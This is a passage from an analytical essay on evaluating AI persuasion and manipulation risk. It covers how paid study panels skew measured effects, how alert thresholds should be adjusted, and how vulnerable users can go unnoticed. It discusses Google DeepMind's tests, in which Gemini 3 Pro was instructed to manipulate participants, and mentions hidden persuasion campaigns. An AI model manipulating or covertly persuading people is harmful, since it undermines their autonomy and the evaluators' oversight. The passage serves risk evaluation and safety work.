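kτ_B / kτ_A = τ_B / τ_A

The panel gives the right ratio between A and B because both effects are multiplied by the same k. If k is 0.6, for example, population effects of 10 and 15 points become 6 and 9 points in the panel, and B is 50% more persuasive than A in both cases. But if the cut-off is 12 points, B should trigger an alert, and its panel result of 9 points won't trigger one.

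The k cancels only if it is the same for both models. Suppose 60% of users are wary of chatbots and 40% trust them, while 90% of the panel are wary. The old model moves wary people by 4 points and trusting people by 8. The new model also moves wary people by 4 points, but trusting people by 20. The average effect rises from 5.6 to 10.4 points among users but only from 4.4 to 5.6 in the panel, an increase that a study of a few hundred people could easily miss.

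Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also hide a gradual increase. If five successive models each gain 3 points and no study is large enough to detect a gain that small, the total effect grows by 15 points without a single significant result. Google DeepMind's flashcards help because they provide a fixed baseline, as long as the company keeps using the same ones. But a chatbot will look less dangerous if the cards are unusually persuasive, as the health cards used by Akbulut and colleagues were.

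An odds ratio can also obscure how many people changed their minds. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 5% to 9.5% and a rate of 40% to 57%. If panel members sign petitions more readily than other people, the same odds ratio will mean a different number of additional signatures in the population.

A developer can adjust an absolute threshold for the panel. Let C be the population effect at the critical level, and g the improvement the developer expects before its next test. The effect measured in the panel should then trigger an alert at or below

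alert threshold = k × (C − g)

If C is 15 points, g is 3 and k is 0.6, the threshold should be 7.2 points. Without the adjustment for the panel, it would be 12. The developer should also allow for chance variation.

The value of k is poorly known, and it could also be above 1. If differences between participants explained the whole gap between the Prolific members and the voters Velez and colleagues studied, k would be between 1.6 and 2.3 for those voters. A k of 2.3 would put the threshold at nearly 28 points. A cautious developer would choose a value of k near the bottom of the plausible range.

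Google DeepMind says that its decisions include a safety margin for the limits of its tests, and that it applies safeguards whenever it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level. If the company published the value of k it assumes, outsiders could judge whether that margin covers selection effects.

### A vulnerable one per cent

All of these thresholds so far apply to average effects. Suppose a chatbot shifts the opinions of 99% of its users by 5 points and those of the remaining 1% by 40 points. The average shift is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 40, or 5.35 points, so the chatbot stays well below an alert threshold of 10. If it has 100 million users, it still shifts the opinions of a million people by 40 points.

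Vulnerable users will be even harder to notice if they rarely join panels. If they are one fifth as likely to join as everyone else, they make up about 0.2% of the panel, and the panel average is 5.07 points. A group of 421 panel members, the number in the Gemini 3 Pro test, would then have a 43% chance of including no vulnerable users, compared with 1.5% for a random sample of 421 users.

A random sample would not trigger the alert either, because the true average is only 5.35 points. The developer would need another threshold, based on the share of people who change their minds by a large amount.

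Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that comparing average changes in belief can lead to a different conclusion than counting large changes. In their study, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower average belief, and neither direction had a consistent advantage, but arguing against the theory produced more large changes.

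Measuring large changes takes many participants, partly because some people give very different answers the second time for no obvious reason. Suppose 3% of a control group shift by more than 30 points, and a chatbot raises this to 4% in the population by strongly affecting the vulnerable 1%. Researchers would need about 5,300 randomly sampled people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In the panel, the share would rise by only 0.2 percentage points, so they would need more than 100,000 per group.

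It would be more practical to recruit people who are likely to be vulnerable, such as very heavy chatbot users, and test whether they are easier to sway than others on a harmless choice, such as which of two good charities gets a donation. Researchers would have to guess correctly who is vulnerable, and people might respond differently when the choice matters more to them.

### False alarms and false reassurance

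When a developer applies a study's result to a group of people, the result can make a model look more dangerous than it is for that group (a false alarm) or safer than it is (false reassurance). Which error is more likely depends on the study and the group.

| Study and intended use | Main source of error | Likely error | Danger for a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection game, for everyday deception | Players are looking for fakes | Fooling rate too low | False reassurance |
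| Phishing test with consent, for older email users | Participants are active and forewarned | Click rate too low, unless the emails are unusually good | Mostly false reassurance |
| Voting platform, for safety | Most questions give little chance of a dangerous answer | Too few failures | False reassurance |
| Red-teaming contest, for ordinary users | Contestants are trying to break the model | Success rate too high | False alarm |
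| Red-teaming contest, for determined attackers | Attackers can keep trying for longer | Success rate per attempt understates the danger | False reassurance |
| Assigned persuasion chat, for typical users | Researchers pay people to discuss the topic | Effect too large | False alarm |
| Assigned persuasion chat, for dependent users | Dependent users may rarely take part | Effect too small | False reassurance |
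| Trial of AI help for experienced users | People who rely on AI refuse to work without it | Benefit too small | False reassurance |
| Laboratory trial with novices, for determined attackers | Attackers have more time but worse facilities | Unclear | Either |

A persuasion experiment can both overestimate the danger to most users and underestimate it for a few, so multiplying its result by a single correction factor can't fix both errors.

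### Favourable tests or real exposure

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro under conditions that favoured manipulation. It instructed the model to manipulate and had it talk with paid study participants. One reason for testing this way is that a developer has to decide before release, when there is no ordinary use to measure. In its framework, the company also notes that other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the developer does when assessing risk.

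A negative result is more informative when the study's conditions favour finding an effect. If a manipulative chatbot barely influences people who are paid to read its answers closely, it is unlikely to have much influence on similar people who only skim them. This reasoning doesn't extend to people who trust the chatbot far more than any participant does.

Such studies can also detect effects on behaviour. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. This result would be hard to explain as politeness on a questionnaire.

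The case for measuring real exposure is that people can ignore even a very persuasive model. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI is already better than the best human persuaders and every political campaign can use it, we should see its effects outside studies, and that there is no evidence of them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes the ability to persuade from real-world influence, which may be harder to achieve.

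Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*, mentions that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk with an AI about politics. Even if the conversation moved each of the 73 by 10 points, the average shift across all 8,000 would be 0.09 points.

The lack of visible persuasion is some evidence against a large effect, but weaker evidence against a small one. Elections and opinion polls fluctuate too much to reveal a shift of half a point, and anyone running a secret influence campaign has good reason to hide its success. Exposure could also increase. Huxiu warns that small effects could add up if AI became the main way people search, shop and get political information, but adds that people have often exaggerated the influence of new media. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, hidden persuasion reached many people who hadn't asked to discuss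 the topic, but it hardly changed their views.

Favourable conditions make most sense for an alert threshold because crossing it leads to further analysis, not an automatic ban. An unnecessary analysis is a much smaller problem than severe harm. But frequent false alarms would put pressure on a company to raise its thresholds or take them less seriously. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an earlier Google model, crossed the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google DeepMind then revised its framework to reflect real-world harm more closely, and Gemini 3 Pro did not cross the new threshold, even though it did better on some biology tests. The revision may have been justified, and the company kept its safeguards, but outsiders can't judge the change without knowing both thresholds.

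Evidence about exposure is more useful for deciding whether a model has reached the critical level, since that level is defined partly by expected harm. If 1% of a chatbot's 100 million users encounter a manipulative message, and the message persuades 10% of them, it persuades 100,000 people. A developer could estimate the share of users exposed from how people used earlier models, then check the estimate after release.

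If the company later adds the chatbot to a search engine and exposure rises to 20%, the same model will persuade 2 million people. Google DeepMind's framework allows for monitoring after release, but it ties new capability assessments mainly to changes in the model. A large change in how people use the model should also trigger a new assessment for manipulation.
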